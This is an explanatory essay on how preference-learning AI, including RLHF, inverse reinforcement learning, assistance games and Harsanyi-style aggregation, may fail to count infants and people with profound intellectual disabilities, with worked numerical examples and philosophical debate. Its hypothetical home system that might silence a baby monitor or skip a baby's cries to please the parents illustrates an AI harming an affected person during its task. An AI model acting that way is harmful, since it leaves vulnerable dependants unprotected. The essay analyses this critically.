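# Infants and severely cognitively impaired people in AI that learns human preferences

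## How preference-learning AI works and whom it may leave out

Preference-learning AI estimates what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour, and acts to satisfy it. Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people would wish, treats this as how a good system should behave. Infants and people with the most severe cognitive impairments cannot state what they want, and they may not have the kind of reflective preferences that this approach is meant to satisfy. It is therefore unclear whether such a system gives them full consideration.

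A home system might run the heating, the appliances and the baby monitor for two parents and their three-month-old. It has learned from thermostat settings, spoken commands and the times a parent overrode it, and it now predicts both adults well. They like a cool flat at night, the washing machine running at two in the morning when electricity is cheap, and as little crying as possible. The system has learned nothing from the baby except that its noise makes the parents get up. Warming the nursery might end the disturbance, but so might turning down the monitor. The parents would be horrified if the system turned down the monitor, and it has probably learned enough about them to predict that, but the baby's protection then depends entirely on the parents.

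A preference is a ranking of options by how much someone wants them. The explainer *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* gives the example that someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to clementines will also prefer apples to clementines. The options can be as large as two versions of a whole life. Economists often use a looser definition, in which a preference is any ranking that fits a person's choices. A considered preference is one that a person holds after understanding the options and reflecting on them.

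A utility function assigns a number to each option in the ranking, so that U(apple) > U(banana) > U(clementine), which gives a machine a quantity to maximise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the justification for this step to representation theorems, the most famous of which is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. These theorems show that a utility function can represent any ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality. One of the usual axioms is completeness, which requires that, for every pair of options, the person ranks one above the other or is indifferent.

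The word "principal" comes from economics, where an employer (the principal) tries to get an employee (the agent) to do what the employer wants. In AI, a principal is a person whose preferences the system is meant to satisfy. The two parents are principals of the home system, but the baby who lives with them is not.

### Three ways of learning what people want

Chatbots made reinforcement learning from human feedback familiar. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) recounts that the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, were 40 contractors who worked from detailed instructions on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI's own paper, *Training language models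 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that they were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases, and the company's customers supplied the prompts. OpenAI did not claim that these groups were the right source of preferences. An earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had called it important to include members of the affected groups among the raters. Developers cannot follow that advice for infants, because a rater has to read two answers and pick one.

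Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their actions, without ratings. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a goal expressed as a numerical reward and searching for the actions that earn the most of it. Quanta Magazine describes a robot at the University of Texas that watches a person lay a fork to the left of a plate. The first demonstration leaves open whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, and a few more settle it. In the Bayesian version, the system assigns a probability to each goal a person might have and updates these probabilities with each act it observes. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist most closely associated with the approach, gave an example in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. An observer would presume that a man pressing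 buttons at a cash machine is withdrawing money, until they noticed someone filming him. The inference works only if people act roughly as their goals would lead them to act, with some allowance for error, and a newborn's flailing arms probably don't meet that condition.

In an assistance game, originally called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", a human and an AI assistant share the same reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines a round as follows. A hidden state θ stands for what the human currently wants. The human knows θ and takes an action a_H. The assistant sees a_H, but not θ, and responds with an action a_A. Both then receive the reward r(a_H, a_A; θ). In this version the assistant also observes the reward, but not what a different response would have earned. Because the assistant does well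 only when the human does, it has an incentive to work out θ, and the human has an incentive to help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the result as a kind of teaching, in which the human chooses actions partly to inform the assistant, and the assistant interprets them as chosen for that purpose.

The game is attractive for safety because it gives an uncertain machine a reason to ask. In an example reported by Quanta Magazine, Robbie the robot is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel room. Robbie estimates that the room's value to her is between −40 and +60, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose every value in that range is equally likely. If Robbie asks first, Harriet says yes only when she would gain, which is 60 per cent of the time. Her average gain in those cases is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Booking without asking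 is worth only 10, so Robbie asks.

If the three-month-old takes Harriet's place, with a choice about the nursery instead of a hotel, and the reply is no better than a coin toss, asking is worth half of 10, or 5. The machine then does better to act on its own estimate. Rohin Shah, summarising the original paper on this game for the Alignment Newsletter, notes more generally that a machine fairly confident of its plan may act without waiting for a person's answers if those answers are unreliable. The deference that protects adults therefore weakens when the person cannot give a meaningful answer. Watching the baby's reactions might restore some of it, depending on how much those reactions reveal.

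Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) contains the clearest statement of the programme, in three principles. Each has a counterpart in the assistance game.

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." In the game, the reward that both players pursue is the human's.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Only the human knows θ, and the machine has to work with probabilities.
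3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." The machine learns about θ from what the human does.

Russell defines "behavior" very broadly, and in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) he counted everything people have ever written, filmed or broadcast as evidence. A machine could use this material to form a general expectation about human beings, then refine it for each individual it meets. *Human Compatible* even envisages a separate model for every person on Earth, each predicting which life that person would prefer (Gardels reprints the passage in *Human-Compatible AI*). Read literally, this includes every newborn, and the machine could start from the large amount adults have written about babies. But it would have far less to go on when refining its expectation for a particular newborn than for an adult, who soon turns out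 to be a vegan or a Trump voter (Russell's examples).

Russell told Quanta Magazine that his idea for AI that learns human preferences began on the Paris metro in 2014, with the thought that the purpose of AI was "the aggregate quality of human experience". He turned to preferences afterwards, when he asked how a machine could know what that was. For most adults, quality of experience and satisfied preferences overlap a good deal, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are among those who object to preferences as a target for anyone. A baby can be comfortable or in pain whether or not it has preferences in the technical sense, so targeting preferences instead of experience could disadvantage it more than most adults.

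### The people concerned

Newborns sleep most of the day and communicate mainly by crying, grimacing, sucking and turning towards or away from things. The same cry can signal hunger, cold or a trapped finger. By the end of the first year, most infants reach for one toy and ignore another, refuse a spoon, and point. These are behavioural preferences, stable tendencies to approach or accept one thing over another, and they are not evidence that the infant has reflected on what it wants. Nearly all infants will later form considered preferences, which a system could ask them about in fifteen years.

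For people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD), that day usually never comes. Herbuela, Karita and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning-based investigation on the inclusion of location and weather parameters, dataset recalibration*, describe people with PIMD as having an estimated IQ below 25 and limited or no use of their hands, arms and legs. They communicate through movements, sounds, postures, muscle tension and facial expressions, which are often minute and lack the shared meanings of words or signs. In one example, a man in a nursing home makes sounds while bending and stretching his right leg at 11:40 in the morning. A caregiver concludes that he is hungry and tells him that lunch is coming, and he stops. These signals differ from person to person, and usually only parents, teachers, therapists and others close to the person can interpret them. Without such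 an interpreter, a machine would have to interpret the man's behaviour from only his sounds, his movements and the time of day.

Infants and people who have had PIMD from birth or early infancy are called never-competent because they have not yet been able to form considered preferences. This separates them from two groups who can look similar. People with advanced dementia or in a coma usually had considered preferences once, and a system or a relative can try to reconstruct what they would have decided from their letters, purchases, friendships and perhaps written instructions. People in a locked-in state are conscious and have preferences as rich as anyone's, but paralysis leaves them almost no way to express them beyond blinking or moving their eyes. They need a better means of communication, such as an eye-tracker or a device that reads brain signals. Neither approach can provide considered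 preferences for never-competent people, who have no earlier ones to reconstruct and no current ones to communicate. A better means of communication may convey their discomfort or delight, but not a view on where to live.

### Where someone can drop out

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that anyone who bases an AI's conduct on the views of a group must first decide who belongs to the group, how to find out what its members think, and how to combine the results. Designers cannot leave these decisions to the machine, because its answer would depend on how they set it up. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which came about when men voted for it. He is writing about ethical views, but designers face the same decisions when an AI learns preferences, and they can leave infants out at each one.

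Developers must first decide who the AI's principals are, meaning the people whose preferences it serves. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers often give users what their clicks suggest they want, which limits the principals to people who click. Some proposals deliberately include infants. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a very advanced AI, would have the machine do what all existing humans would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that they would agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* argues for including very young children, even though they can't vote, because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, the children will be present in the future that the machine shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. Baum is less concerned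 about leaving children out. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and he thinks excluding them is arguably unfair in itself, but perhaps of no great consequence so long as their parents are included, since parents invest so heavily in their children. Relying on parents is reasonable for the baby in the example, but it does much less for a disabled adult whose parents have died.

Including a person achieves little if the system cannot interpret any evidence about them. Infants and people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) cannot compare and rate a model's answers, so inference from their behaviour must rely on signs such as cries, reaching and muscle tension. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that data on preferences cannot guide a system where the person has no preference between the options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty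 about which utility function a human has from uncertainty about whether the human has one at all. The assistance game represents only the first kind, so a machine built on it would keep searching for a baby's utility function and treat every gap in the evidence as something it had yet to learn. Baum mentions measurement by proxy as a way around missing evidence, in which someone available describes the views of someone who is not.

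Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik note in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's values implicitly or indirectly, so nobody may have chosen how much weight each person gets. For example, a rater who supplies more comparisons has more influence on a chatbot, and someone who supplies none has no influence. Even a person who is formally given equal weight can have no influence when the evidence about them is poor. Suppose a home system counts a baby's interests equally and is deciding whether to run the washing machine at two o'clock. The hum might soothe the baby (+10) or wake it (−10), and the system thinks these are equally likely. The expected effect on the baby is therefore zero, so the system runs the machine to save the parents a little money (+1), just as it would have if it had ignored the baby. A better system would take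 into account how much it could learn, run the machine once at low speed, and listen for the baby's reaction.

Suppose an AI system's principals are a baby's two parents, and it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. Suppose also that each parent's utility combines selfish interests with concern for the baby: U₁ = S₁ + c₁B and U₂ = S₂ + c₂B, where B is how well things go for the baby. The baby's good then has a total weight of w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ in the objective. This is indirect counting, because the baby's good is included only through the principals' concern. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* uses the same idea to describe the position of any being whose own volition a system leaves out, though it focuses mainly on animals and digital minds. Indirect weight can be large. If both parents have weight 1 and a concern of 0.6, the baby's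 good has a weight of 1.2, more than either parent's selfish interests. In an institution where the only two principals are staff, each with weight 1 and a concern of 0.05, the baby's good has a weight of 0.1.

Direct counting adds a separate term, w₃B, which stays in the objective whatever anyone else feels. B could stand for preferences, comfort, health or anything else that makes a life go better for the person living it, though a strict reading of Russell's first principle would admit only preferences. Full consideration is direct counting that gives an interest the same weight as an adult principal's equal interest. An hour of cold in the nursery then counts for as much as an equally unpleasant hour of cold in the parents' bedroom, even on a night when both parents would rather sleep. The baby still gets no say in the choice of electricity supplier, because its only interest in that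 choice is staying warm.

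## Whether infants and profoundly impaired people have preferences in the required sense

A system that counts only preferences can count a baby's good only to the extent that the baby has preferences, which depends on how "preference" is defined. A newborn who turns away from a bright lamp has a preference under the weakest definition, but no newborn, and no one with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD), has any under the definition Russell uses in *Human Compatible*. The definitions in between are worth separating because a preference utilitarian, who judges acts by how far they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, can do more for a being that meets more of them.

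### A scale of demands

The entries below are rough, and people with PIMD differ from one another more than a few words can show.

| What a preference requires | Newborns | One-year-olds | People with PIMD | Most adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the signs may be minute | Yes |
| Desire with a represented object | Doubtful | Yes, for a toy or a parent | Some do; for others it is hard to tell | Yes |
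| Stable ranking | A few tastes and comforts at most | Among familiar things | Often, among familiar things | Over much of life, with gaps |
| Ranking of whole future lives | No | No | No | Roughly |
| Considered preference | No | No | No | On some matters |

A woodlouse moves towards some things and away from others, but movement alone gives a preference utilitarian nothing to satisfy. A newborn's grimace matters because the newborn almost certainly feels something, and a felt wish for that feeling to stop is already a minimal preference. It counts as much as an adult's equally strong wish. Someone who can barely move can have such a wish too. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, thinks it is probably meaningless to speak of a preference that could affect no actual or hypothetical choice, but a woman who would pull her hand off a hot radiator if she could move her arm has a preference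 that meets this condition.

To have a desire with a represented object, a creature must have in mind the thing it wants. Hunger might be only a discomfort that milk happens to end, whereas a one-year-old who crawls round the sofa after a lost ball wants the ball. The man in the nursing home who went quiet when his caregiver told him lunch was coming may have wanted lunch, or he may have liked the caregiver's voice. The economist John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes a desire as a favourable attitude to one object and a preference as a ranking of such attitudes. On his definition, "Jack desires A" means that Jack prefers having A to not having it. A single desire therefore gives a preference utilitarian one comparison. This is enough to count taking the child's ball away against whoever did it, but not to determine whether the child would rather have the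 ball or its mother.

Preferences in the required sense form a stable ranking, an order of several things that stays roughly the same from day to day. A machine can build a utility function from such a ranking, and a preference utilitarian can use it to decide which want to satisfy when only one can be. A one-year-old's ranking covers a handful of toys, foods and faces, and may collapse when the child is tired. Some people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) favour the same song or carer for years. They haven't thought these preferences over, but adults often haven't thought theirs over either. Harsanyi uses the word "unreasoned" for preferences that come from inborn drives and from repeating whatever was satisfying before, and gives the example of a habitual coffee drinker who has never compared coffee with other morning drinks. He excludes "spurious" preferences,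 such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash their hands. This exclusion matters for people with PIMD because someone who rocks or bites a hand all afternoon may be enjoying it, in distress or unable to stop, and a system that simply counted the hours would record a strong preference.

Russell's own definition is much more demanding. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience, and then saying which life they prefer or that they are indifferent. In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes of preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each. A baby shown the two films would respond to the faces and the noise. To say which life it preferred, it would need language, memory and the idea that the person on the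 screen is itself, and a chooser given all of these would hardly be the same baby.

Adults don't fully pass this test either. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* objects that nobody could conceive of all the different lives a person could live. Still, an adult can compare living in Leeds with living in Lisbon, which gives a system a partial answer to extend. A newborn can't make even that comparison. *Which animals realize which types of subjective welfare*, an essay on animal minds, contains an ingenious way round this, which the essay concedes is probably controversial. If a creature's view of its life takes in only the present moment, then its present feeling is its view of its whole life. Applied to a baby, this would mean that its life could go from terrible to splendid within ten minutes, after a feed. A system could use that to decide when to feed the baby, but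 not whether the baby should have an operation.

Russell acknowledges that newborns are a difficulty because they "certainly lack" the rich, culturally informed preferences of adults. He treats this as part of a wider problem, which is that people's preferences change and a machine must decide which version of a person to serve. For an infant, the machine could serve the future adult, but it would also be helping to form that adult and might produce one who was easy to please. People with PIMD have no later self of this kind. In *Human Compatible*, Russell also assumes that humans care about what happens, meaning that they have roughly coherent and fairly stable preferences about the future, and he says that "beneficial" would otherwise have no meaning. This assumption fits people with PIMD badly. Russell is writing about people in general, but applied to one newborn with meningitis, the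 assumption would imply that antibiotics could not benefit it, which is plainly false.

Considered preferences are the most demanding kind, and Harsanyi's account of them is the standard one. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* separates a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from their "true" preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi's later paper describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A. His preference is easy to correct because he already wants to get well and lacks only the facts about the two drugs.

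An infant's preferences can be idealised a little when it spits out its medicine, since it wants the ache to stop and the medicine would stop it. This is harder for a woman with PIMD whose doctors propose a risky operation on her spine. She has no wish about how to weigh years of easier breathing against the chance of dying in surgery, so new facts would have nothing to correct. The idealisation would have to supply her reasoning and most of her values too. Harsanyi holds that a person's own wants are the final criterion of what is good for them, a principle he calls "preference autonomy". A preference utilitarian who accepts this can overrule what an adult wants today by appealing to what that person would want on reflection. Whoever decides about the operation can't make that appeal and has to rely on some other view of what is good for the woman.

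### Frey's argument from language

R. G. Frey, an American philosopher, argued that creatures without language don't even have desires. If he was right, infants and people without symbolic language meet no standard on the scale beyond approach and avoidance. His book *Interests and Rights* (1980) disputed the claim that animals have rights because they have interests. Frey argued that having needs isn't enough for the kind of interest that matters morally, since a tractor needs oil, and that a creature must want things.

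1. Desire needs belief. A book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible does so because he believes that his collection lacks one.
2. To believe this is to believe that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true.
3. A creature without language cannot believe that any sentence is true.
4. So it has no beliefs, and therefore no desires.

Frey accepted that this applies to human infants as well as to cats and dogs. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), he nevertheless insists that animals are conscious and can suffer, and denies them only the "reflective awareness" that lets people see experiences as their own. Together, these views oddly imply that a baby with colic would suffer without wanting the colic to stop, although wanting it to stop seems to be a large part of suffering.

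The collector is a convenient example for the first premise, that desires require beliefs, because nobody wants a Gutenberg Bible without having many beliefs about books. Thirst doesn't seem to require such beliefs. Frey considered whether some simple desires involve no belief. He argued that a creature is either aware of having such a desire, which takes self-consciousness, or unaware of it, in which case there is little reason to credit it with the desire at all. But a baby can feel thirsty without thinking that it is thirsty. Frey's dilemma leaves out this possibility, which is probably the usual one even for adults.

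The second premise is the weakest. Someone who speaks only Finnish and someone who speaks only Korean can both believe that it is raining, though they hold no sentence true in common, so what they believe must be something other than a sentence. Tom Regan, who answered Frey at length in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), added that children need beliefs in order to learn language. A child learns the word "ball" partly by grasping that the adult is talking about that round thing on the floor, so if beliefs required language, it is hard to see how anyone could learn a first language.

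The third premise is unconvincing unless belief means assent to a sentence. The philosopher Frank Ramsey compared a belief to a map by which we steer. On accounts like his, a belief is an internal state that depends on how things seem and combines with desires to guide action. The child who looks behind the sofa, finds no ball and tries under the table has such a state and has just revised it. Humphreys (2008), in *Animal Thoughts on Factory Farms*, gives the example of a dog that sits by its bowl at dinnertime and believes food is coming, without wondering whether it will be chicken or biscuits. She is answering the philosopher Michael Leahy, who held that animals cannot dread slaughter because they have no words for it, but her reply applies equally well to Frey. She also cites Jean Mandler's research, in which babies formed concepts, drew inductive inferences and remembered past events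 before they could speak.

Donald Davidson defended a more careful version of the claim that belief requires language. He thought that having beliefs requires understanding that a belief can be mistaken, and that only speakers who interpret one another gain this understanding. This is a demanding requirement for a child who looks under a table for something, and most of what a home system needs to know about the child's wants doesn't depend on whether the child meets it.

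So Frey's argument fails as a general proof, but that does not show that any particular person has beliefs. Mandler's babies were not newborns, and a man who cannot move his arms cannot show what he believes by searching behind a sofa. Beliefs without words are also hard to identify precisely. When a ten-month-old cries for its mother, it may want her, the smell of her jumper, or just to be held by someone. A system that decided the baby just wanted to be held might offer a heated, rocking cradle, and the mistake could go unnoticed for some time.

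### Singer on killing and replaceability

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer was for decades the best-known preference utilitarian. He did not deny that infants have preferences, and his principle of equal consideration of interests gives a baby's pain the same weight as an adult's equally bad pain. But when he discusses killing in *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of his *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) separates self-aware beings, whom he calls persons, from beings that are merely conscious. A merely conscious being wants things now, but has no picture of itself in the future and expects nothing when it falls asleep. Killing it instantly and painlessly would not thwart any preference it had.

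Newborns are not persons in this sense. A home AI system built on the theory, with a separate term for the baby's own preferences, would keep the nursery warm for the baby's sake but protect the baby's life only for the parents' sake.

McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, finds it highly implausible that there is no moral objection to killing a newborn, and explains how Singer tried to avoid this conclusion. Singer allowed that pleasure and happiness have some value whether or not anyone wants them, so he could object to killing an infant because it prevents the happiness the infant would have had. But he took this value to be impersonal, meaning it doesn't matter whose life contains it. Creating another infant with an equally happy life would then make up for the loss, which is what Singer meant by calling such beings replaceable.

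Singer applied the idea to animals first and accepted that it must also hold for humans at a similar mental level. *Taking Life* gives the example of cloned children who never develop mentally beyond infancy and live happily until their keepers kill them for their organs. Singer used the example, without recommending the practice, to challenge people who defend eating meat by arguing that farmers replace the animals they kill, since they would have to defend killing these children too.

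Singer's conclusions about real infants caused far more anger. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), he and Helga Kuhse argued that it can be right to end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. *Practical Ethics* discusses a newborn with haemophilia whose parents would have another, healthier child only if this one died. On the "total" view, which adds up the happiness of everyone who will exist, including anyone the decision brings into existence, Singer concluded that killing the infant would be right if it had no bad effects on anyone else. The calculation would change if the parents loved the child or a couple wanted to adopt it.

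Disability advocates attacked the assumption that the second child would be happier. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer with a neuromuscular disease who debated Singer at Princeton in 2002, argued that disability is a poor guide to how good a life is, and that non-disabled people consistently misjudge lives like hers. This is a serious objection to the haemophilia example but not to the claim about self-awareness, because Johnson could obviously want to go on living. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has profound cognitive disabilities, challenges how that claim is applied. She objects that philosophers classify people like Sesha without knowing them, and describes her daughter's affection and love of music. A woman who brightens at half past five, when her father usually comes home, may well have expectations that a stranger would miss. Kittay's objection therefore casts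 doubt on judgments about who is merely conscious, though a newborn may in fact have no expectations.

In *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), Don Marquis argued that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, including experiences and projects they would later have come to value. This reason doesn't depend on what the victim wants, and it applies as strongly to newborns as to adults. It applies to people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities to the extent that their futures contain things of value, and there is no good reason to think that years of music and company are worth little.

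Philosophers who accepted Singer's starting points also attacked his line between infants and persons. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a new person's satisfied preferences couldn't make up for an adult's thwarted wish to live, if all that matters is how much preference is satisfied overall. Singer answered with what he called the debit view, on which creating a preference is like taking on a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. This is why nobody makes themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this view, satisfying new preferences cannot compensate for thwarting old ones. Singer recognized that the view awkwardly implies it would have been better if nobody had been born, since everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied.

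McMahan thinks the debit view is untenable, partly because people start life with no desires at all. If satisfying the desires they acquire only returned them to neutral, satisfying preferences could never make a life good. Adding happiness as a separate value doesn't justify the distinction between adults and infants either. Happiness must be able to outweigh frustrated preferences, or having children would be wrong, but then the happiness of enough new people could also outweigh one adult's wish to live. McMahan still believes, on different grounds, that some animals and some human beings are replaceable. But if he is right about the debit view, preference utilitarianism does not by itself give adults a protection that infants lack.

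Singer changed his position more than once. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) describes an early revision. The first edition of *Practical Ethics* had tentatively used the total view for beings without self-consciousness and, for persons, a "prior existence" view that counts only those who exist or will exist anyway. The second edition dropped this combination. By 2014, in *The Point of View of the Universe*, written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he had abandoned preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. This view gives an infant's enjoyment the same standing as an adult's, but partly by lowering the adult's status, since, as McMahan notes, it makes persons replaceable too, other things being equal.

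Harsanyi's main argument against hedonism is that people want real friends and real achievements, and would not be content with a convincing illusion of them. This is persuasive for adults, but a newborn has no such desires, so the argument gives little reason to measure a newborn's good by its preferences instead of by how it feels.

### Indifference, no preference and an unknown preference

Whatever definition of preference its designers choose, a learning system will face decisions for which it has no preference to record for someone. The person may be indifferent, may have no preference, or may have one that the system has not yet discovered. An indifferent person has compared the options and finds them equally good, so a small improvement to one will settle the choice. For example, someone indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the tea if it comes with a biscuit. A person with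 no preference has not ranked the options, perhaps because they cannot conceive of them, so adding the biscuit would not settle the choice.

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman with PIMD has to leave her parents' house for one of two residential homes. Home A is cheaper, so the other people concerned value it at 1, relative to a baseline of 0 for Home B. If she has stayed in both and is equally content in each, her own entry is 0 and the system rightly picks A.

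Now suppose she has no preference because she cannot conceive of living in A or B, and that A has no nurse at night, so she is more likely to die young there. She also has no preference about how long she lives, so a system that records only preferences again enters 0 for her and picks A. If the system instead gives her lost years a value of −8, A's total is −7 and it picks B.

Finally, suppose she would be much happier in one of the homes, by 10, but nobody knows which. As with the baby and the washing machine, the even chances average out at 0, and the system picks A again, for an expected total of 1. A fortnight's trial in each home, which would take 2 off the total, would do better if her carers can tell from her behaviour which one suits her. Half the time she would prefer A, for a total of 11, and half the time she would go to B, for 0. The average is 5.5, or 3.5 after subtracting 2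 for the trial. Russell says more generally that a machine may replace uncertainty about someone's objectives with an average only when it cannot get more evidence. He also reports that an uncertain robot will usually avoid changing things whose value to the human it doesn't know. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't help this woman if her parents have died and she has to move.

Entering 0 in all three cases would record indifference rather than missing information. It looks neutral, and it is tempting because the completeness axiom of utility theory leaves no entry for someone who has not compared the options. But only the differences between values carry information, since adding a constant to every value in a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function changes none of the choices it represents. If all of the woman's entries are 0, every difference is also 0, and the system treats her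 as indifferent between a home with a night nurse and one without. Filling the blanks with what most people want, or with an estimate of her welfare, would also be a moral choice, but either would at least give her safety some weight.

Some people have argued explicitly for giving certain preferences zero weight. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Russell proposes to "zero out" sadism and envy in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online. Harsanyi's sadist remains a member of the moral community with the rest of his personality, so his preferences for dinner and a warm bed still count. If a system treats every blank in the woman's record as a zero, it can end up giving her less weight than Harsanyi gives the sadist, without anyone having offered a reason.

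## Counting them directly or through other people's concern

The zeros in the disabled woman's record did harm because the system added everyone's numbers together. Most proposals for an AI that serves several people involve a sum like this, and the usual defence is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem does not settle whom to include in the sum or how much weight to give each person, and those two choices largely determine what infants and people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) get from the system.

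### Harsanyi's theorem

In the theorem, a group of people and a planner, here an AI system, all rank the same options, including lotteries over them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version has four assumptions.

1. Each person's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function Uᵢ can represent them.
2. The AI's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. Whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the AI prefers it too.
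4. Everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is.

It follows that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the weights are the same in every state of the world and under every policy. A baby therefore cannot have a higher weight on nights when it is ill. Any urgency has to appear as a larger difference between its utility with help and its utility without it.

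*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves the theorem with a pay-off matrix, which has a row for each person, a column for each option, and a further row for the AI's evaluation. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI must be too, so its row can depend only on the people's rows. The dependence must be linear because each person and the AI value a coin toss between two outcomes at the average of the outcomes' values. The AI's row must therefore be a weighted sum of the people's rows, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

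A baby counts in the theorem only if someone gives it a row. If only its two parents have rows and both would rather turn down the monitor, the third assumption requires the AI to prefer that too. If the baby also has a row and is better off with the monitor on, turning it down no longer suits everyone with a row, so the assumption no longer requires the AI to prefer it.

Even if the baby has a row, its weight can be zero. An AI that did whatever the father wanted would meet all four assumptions, with a weight of 1 for him and 0 for the mother and baby, because he prefers whatever all three prefer. *Measure of Morality* (2025) uses a stronger condition, strong Pareto, under which the AI must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. It also assumes that every combination of individual utilities is possible, including one in which only the baby gains. Every weight must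 then be above zero, but it can be as small as 0.001. If the baby has no preferences, all the entries in its row are the same, as in the woman's row of zeros, and the row doesn't affect the AI's choices at any weight.

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes shared probabilities. It fails when people use their own subjective probabilities, and two parents may well disagree about whether a baby left to cry will settle in five minutes. The baby has no view on this, so a system that counts the baby directly has to supply the probabilities itself. The baby's expected utility then depends partly on the system's estimates.

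Harsanyi gave a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being each member of society. This chooser would want the average life to go as well as possible. Everyone has been a baby, so it would be strange to exclude babies from the people the chooser might turn out to be. But the chooser would still have to decide how good or bad a baby's life is, and a baby's preferences help little with that.

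Designers cannot avoid the question by meeting the assumptions only roughly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when the unanimity condition is violated only slightly, the result is still close to a weighted sum. A home system that nearly meets Harsanyi's conditions therefore gives the baby an approximate weight, perhaps zero, even if nobody chose it.

### The baby who cries at night

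Suppose the home system decides whether to wake the parents every time the baby cries or only for some cries. The numbers below are invented, and w is how much each parent cares about the baby's good relative to their own comfort.

| | Answer every cry | Answer only some |
|---|---|---|
| Each parent's own interests | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Infant | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total without the infant | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Total with direct counting | 1.9 | 1.8 |
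| Total with indirect counting | 1.0 + 1.8w | 1.6 + 0.4w |

If the system leaves the infant out, answering only some cries scores higher, 1.6 to 1.0. If it gives the infant a term of its own, with the same weight as each parent, answering every cry scores higher, 1.9 to 1.8.

With indirect counting, the result depends on w, the weight parents give the baby's good relative to their own comfort. Answering every cry scores higher when 1.0 + 1.8w > 1.6 + 0.4w, which requires w to be above about 0.43. At w = 0.5, the system wakes the parents for every cry. If exhaustion lowers w to 0.4, the system lets some cries pass, though the baby's need hasn't changed.

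One devoted parent can be enough, because only the sum of the two parents' concern matters. A mother with a concern of 0.9 and a father with 0 produce the same decision as two parents with 0.45 each. In an institution where two night staff each have a concern of 0.05, answering only some cries wins by 1.62 to 1.09. If nobody is concerned about the infant, w = 0 and answering only some cries wins by 1.6 to 1.0, the same result as if the infant were not there.

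Direct counting does not guarantee that the baby wins. If a lodger who sleeps as badly as the parents moves in, answering only some cries wins by 2.6 to 2.4. The baby's loss of 0.7 still counts in full, but the three adults' losses of 0.3 each add up to 0.9. Someone who finds that result hard to accept probably objects to adding up small losses at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention rules that instead give all the weight to whoever has the strongest objection. Under such a rule, the baby would win even in a house with twenty adults, because no single adult stands to lose as much as it does.

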